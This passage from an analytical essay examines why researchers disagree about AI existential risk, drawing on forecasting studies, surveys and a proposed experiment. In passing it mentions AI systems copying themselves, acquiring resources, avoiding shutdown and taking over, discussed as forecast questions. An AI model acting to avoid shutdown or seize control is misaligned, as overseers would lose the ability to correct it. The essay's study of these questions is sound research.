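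The timing also makes it hard to tell why researchers changed their minds in 2023. Within a few months, language models became much better, general intelligence looked closer, and famous colleagues began answering journalists' questions about extinction. Hofstadter could be right that his view of the mind collapsed and that dread followed, but Hinton's warnings might have frightened him even if his view hadn't changed.

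People also remember their own reasons imperfectly. According to Shivaune Field, Hinton said in the 2026 lecture that throughout his career he and his peers had assumed neural networks more intelligent than people would be a good thing. That is hard to reconcile with what he said in 2015, though perhaps he believed both things at different moments.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out what would change the minds of people who disagreed strongly about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 concerned people spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and arguing. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events, and the other two were experts. The concerned participants were all experts suggested by the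 project's funder and the effective altruism community. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

At the start of the discussion, the median sceptic gave AI a 0.10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Some of this small change was unrelated to the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three attributed this to the attention AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

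Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so the participants weren't simply misunderstanding each other. Similarly, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither specialists nor superforecasters in an earlier tournament materially changed the other side's views in four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Scholars in other fields who work with their opponents also rarely abandon a theory, though in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* about 34% reported that somebody had updated their beliefs.

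Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would bring the two groups closer. The best question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would conclude that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the wild. In the median pair for this question, a sceptic with the pseudonym Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2%, and a concerned participant called Yael put it at 22.9%.

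| | Blake's estimate of catastrophe | Yael's estimate of catastrophe | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake thought there was a 15% chance that testers would find the abilities, and Yael thought 31.5%. Averaging their odds gives about 22%, so the gap they should expect to have afterwards is

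0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7 points

or about 5% less than before. (Rosenberg and colleagues publish a slightly lower expected gap, 21.48 points.) All of the improvement comes from the case in which nothing alarming happens and Yael relaxes a little. If testers do find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake hardly moves, and they disagree more than ever.

### What the two groups disagreed about

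Theories of intelligence did come up. One sceptic wrote that language models are just models of language, and another expected that AI would need new conceptual breakthroughs to go beyond pattern matching. A third doubted that most extinction scenarios could happen without a huge advance in robotics. The concerned participants replied that existing methods might be enough and that an AI could get people to act for it.

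But the groups agreed on the question that these theories should affect most, which is how likely AI is to outdo people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median sceptic put the probability at 90% and the median concerned participant at 88%. A theory that general intelligence is impossible or centuries away can't explain the disagreement between these groups, because both expect AI to come close to it this century.

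The robotics question is a more direct test. Participants considered whether, by 2030, an AI system given suitable hands would be able to assemble a complicated model car from written instructions. Flint, the median sceptic on this question, thought it probably would, and put the risk of catastrophe at 1.1% either way. If doubts about robot bodies were the main thing keeping a person's estimate low, success with the car should raise it. But assembling one car wouldn't prove that robots could run a power station, so a sceptic with those doubts might reasonably wait for more evidence.

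The two groups disagreed much more about goals. The sceptics mostly accepted that an advanced AI could have dangerous goals, but thought these were a small fraction of the goals it might have. One asked why people assume an AI would go to the trouble of killing everyone, when nobody has tried to hunt down every cockroach. The concerned participants thought people would be an obstacle to a wide range of goals. Both sides were therefore reasoning from something like the orthogonality thesis, but disagreed about what a machine with an unspecified goal would probably do.

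This reflected different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, so the claim that humanity would rapidly go extinct would need very strong evidence. The concerned group started from what happened to mammoths and other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. They also put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps, whereas the sceptics wanted demonstrations. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction and a collapse in wellbeing.

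These differences are about how much to trust an argument and how fast the world changes, and they could also affect a person's theory of intelligence. For example, someone who distrusts long theoretical arguments may be unimpressed both by a proof that reward-seekers are dangerous and by a formula that defines intelligence for every possible machine.

Participants also expected to learn from their peers. One informative question was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own estimates of catastrophe by 2030. (One of the five, Paul Christiano, shows no sign of becoming less worried. Speaking alongside Hinton in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.) Rosenberg and colleagues think participants' expectation of learning from peers mostly reflects trust in other people's reasoning, though it could also reflect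 a wish to agree with friends.

The project can't show what divides AI researchers in general. It had 11 people on each side, all recruited because they disagreed, and few of the sceptics were AI researchers.

### Knowing the arguments

Severin Field, whose survey found the "tool" and "agent" views of AI, suggests that some scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (a correlation of −0.23). Those who knew the idea well were also less likely to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own (29% against 41%).

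A correlation of −0.23 means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in the answers, so it leaves most scepticism unexplained. It could also come almost entirely from the few safety researchers in the sample. They were 9.3% of respondents, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was about 1.45 standard deviations below everyone else's. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of how spread out the answers are.) Suppose their knowledge of instrumental convergence was 1.9 standard deviations above everyone else's, and that among the other respondents there was no link at all. The correlation across the whole sample would still be

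0.093 × 0.907 × 1.9 × (−1.45) ≈ −0.23

Safety researchers know the term because it is part of their job, and most of them presumably took the job because they were worried about AI. So any link between knowing the term and worrying could just as easily exist because worried people go on to learn it.

Field ran an experiment that can separate the two. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings by Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI misuse that didn't mention general intelligence or extinction. After reading, respondents agreed slightly less that the risks are overstated, but the change could be due to chance. People also reacted in much the same way to very different passages.

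This is weaker evidence against persuasion than it sounds, because only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing the final ratings of two groups that small would usually miss a difference of less than about one point on the five-point scale, though comparing how much each person changed would be more sensitive. The passages also took less than five minutes to read.

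Longer conversations may do more, since about half of the interviewees who answered Gates's follow-up email reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The share was about 45% among people who had accepted the alignment argument and 60% among the rest. But Gates asked only for a yes or no, so some interviewees could have meant that the conversation left them more sceptical. Twelve of the 82 people who replied said they had done something new in their work as a result, but none of the twelve was among the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

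*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Soares and Yudkowsky. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then Kestin questioned him and raised objections for 35. Of the 89 people who answered both before and after, 29 raised their estimate of the risk and six lowered it. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

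So an hour of argument can move newcomers, at least until they get home. Experts have usually heard the arguments before, which may be why they moved so little. However, before the event, people who knew more about the arguments were not significantly more worried than people who knew less. If familiarity were a major cause of worry, they should have been. (An audience that turns out for a book with that title is unusual, of course, and may have arrived worried for all sorts of reasons.)

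The study had no comparison group, and some people may have felt they should look persuaded. Kestin and Soares also didn't ask people what they thought intelligence was, so a newcomer might have left with a new theory of intelligence, an earlier expected date for superintelligence, or just a vivid impression of the speaker.

### Expecting it soon

Hinton and Bengio both became more worried as they came to expect AGI sooner. A similar but weaker pattern appears among people who already work on AI safety. In February 2026, before a summit for leaders in the field, 59 of them gave estimates for publication. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 at 25%, and gave even odds of AGI by 2033. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give somewhat higher estimates of the risk (the correlation between AGI year and risk estimate was −0.25).

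With 59 people, a 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero. Even if the figure is exactly right, timing accounts for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. But almost all of these people expected AGI fairly soon, giving it even odds of arriving by a date between 2027 and 2045. Timing might matter far more in a group that included people who expect AGI in 2200.

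Expecting advanced AI soon could cause worry because it leaves less time to make AI safe. Worry could also lead people to expect it sooner, if frightened people pay more attention to signs of progress, or researchers could pick up both views from the same colleagues. Some of the variation in answers is unrelated to forecasts. One respondent didn't count it as disempowerment if people deliberately hand power to AIs that share many human values, so two people who expected the same future could have given very different answers.

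Researchers' theories of intelligence may still play an indirect role. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and several respondents said they gave later dates for AGI because some of those jobs involve physical work. Someone who thinks machines need bodies to become intelligent would give an even later date.

### Jobs, temperament and choice of field

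Hinton left Google so that he could speak more freely about the dangers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* (2023). This suggests that employers influence what researchers say, though not necessarily what they think. Anonymous surveys should reduce that pressure, and in Grace and colleagues' survey, people in universities and in industry gave the same median estimate of the risk. If working for an AI company made people much less worried, the industry median should have been lower. But academics may have similar interests, since they also want funding and respect for their field, and people who work on AI safety have an interest in the danger being real.

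Careers can also influence theories. LeCun's company needs investors to believe that language models lack something, and Sutton's needs them to believe that machines must keep learning. This would make it hard for either man to say he had been wrong. But both held these theories before they founded the companies, so their theories probably led them to start the companies.

A person's general attitude to change could shape both their theory of intelligence and their view of AI risk. Someone who expects most things to stay the same may think both that intelligence is too complicated to build soon and that disasters are rare. Sutton has suggested that people who like the present are more suspicious of change. Karger and colleagues' tournament provides some indirect evidence for a general disposition, since specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about existential threats overall,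 though the difference was largest for AI. But the specialists' pessimism might come from knowing more about particular threats.

Self-selection can create a correlation or hide one. Suppose 200 researchers expect AGI early and 200 expect it late, and half of each group thinks the risk is high, so timing and worry are unrelated. Now suppose researchers go into AI safety if they either expect AGI early or think the risk is high. The field gets all 200 who expect AGI early, half of whom think the risk is high, and only 100 who expect it late, all of whom think so. A survey of the field would find that people who expect AGI later are more worried. The summit survey found the opposite, so if people did select themselves in this way, the underlying link between expecting AGI early and worry may be stronger than −0.25.

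People may also choose a theory because of the risk view it supports. A researcher who can't bear the thought that their work might kill people has a reason to like the idea that language models only predict words, as does a campaigner who already fears AI to like a definition under which intelligence is compatible with any goal. Hinton and Hofstadter are poor examples, because both moved towards conclusions they hated. Bengio's account of researchers who don't want to think badly of their own work is closer, but it describes people avoiding an argument and doesn't show that they chose a theory to help them avoid it.

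### A study that could separate the causes

Researchers could test these explanations against one another with an experiment on a few thousand AI authors. It would begin by asking each person separately about:

- **theory**, including whether intelligence requires a body, learning from reward or something that language models lack
- **timing**, with dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a clearly defined AGI
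- **agency**, meaning whether such a system would have goals its designers didn't intend
- **values**, meaning how good or bad it would be if AI replaced people
- **risk**, as a probability of a defined catastrophe

The questionnaire would also cover participants' employers, their familiarity with safety arguments and their general attitudes to change. Half the participants would answer the questions about risk first, because people may adjust later answers to match earlier ones.

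Each person would then read one randomly chosen set of evidence and answer the same questions that day and again six months later. The sets should cover different topics. One could discuss people who develop normal intelligence despite severe paralysis, which is evidence about whether thinking needs a body that moves but has little relevance to when anyone will build AGI. Another could give figures on chips and spending, which bear on timing but not on what intelligence is. A control group would read about something else.

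| Explanation | What the experiment would find |
|---|---|
| Theory drives risk views | Evidence about theory changes risk estimates, even when dates for AGI stay the same |
| Timing drives them | Evidence about chips changes risk estimates, and evidence about theory does so only when it changes the dates |
| Familiarity drives them | Safety arguments change risk estimates, mostly among newcomers |
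| Risk views drive theories | Safety arguments change answers about what intelligence requires, without mentioning the subject |
| Attitudes to change drive both | These attitudes predict theory and risk at the start, and evidence about either leaves the other alone |

More than one row could turn out to be true. The effects would also probably be small. Suppose the evidence shifts people's theories by 0.3 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of theory shifts the risk estimate by 0.3. The effect on risk is then only 0.09, and an 80% chance of detecting it would take

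2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.09² ≈ 1,900

people in each group. Asking everyone beforehand makes this much easier. If people's first and second answers correlate at 0.8, the number falls to about 700. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey had 4,260 respondents, enough for six groups of that size, although a survey that asks people to read something and come back in six months would lose many of them.

Reading a few pages may not be enough to change a researcher's theory of intelligence, which some have spent their careers developing. Hofstadter began to doubt his only after a new generation of language models appeared. The same questionnaire could therefore go to a fixed group of researchers every few months, to record what each of them believed before the next surprising advance in AI.
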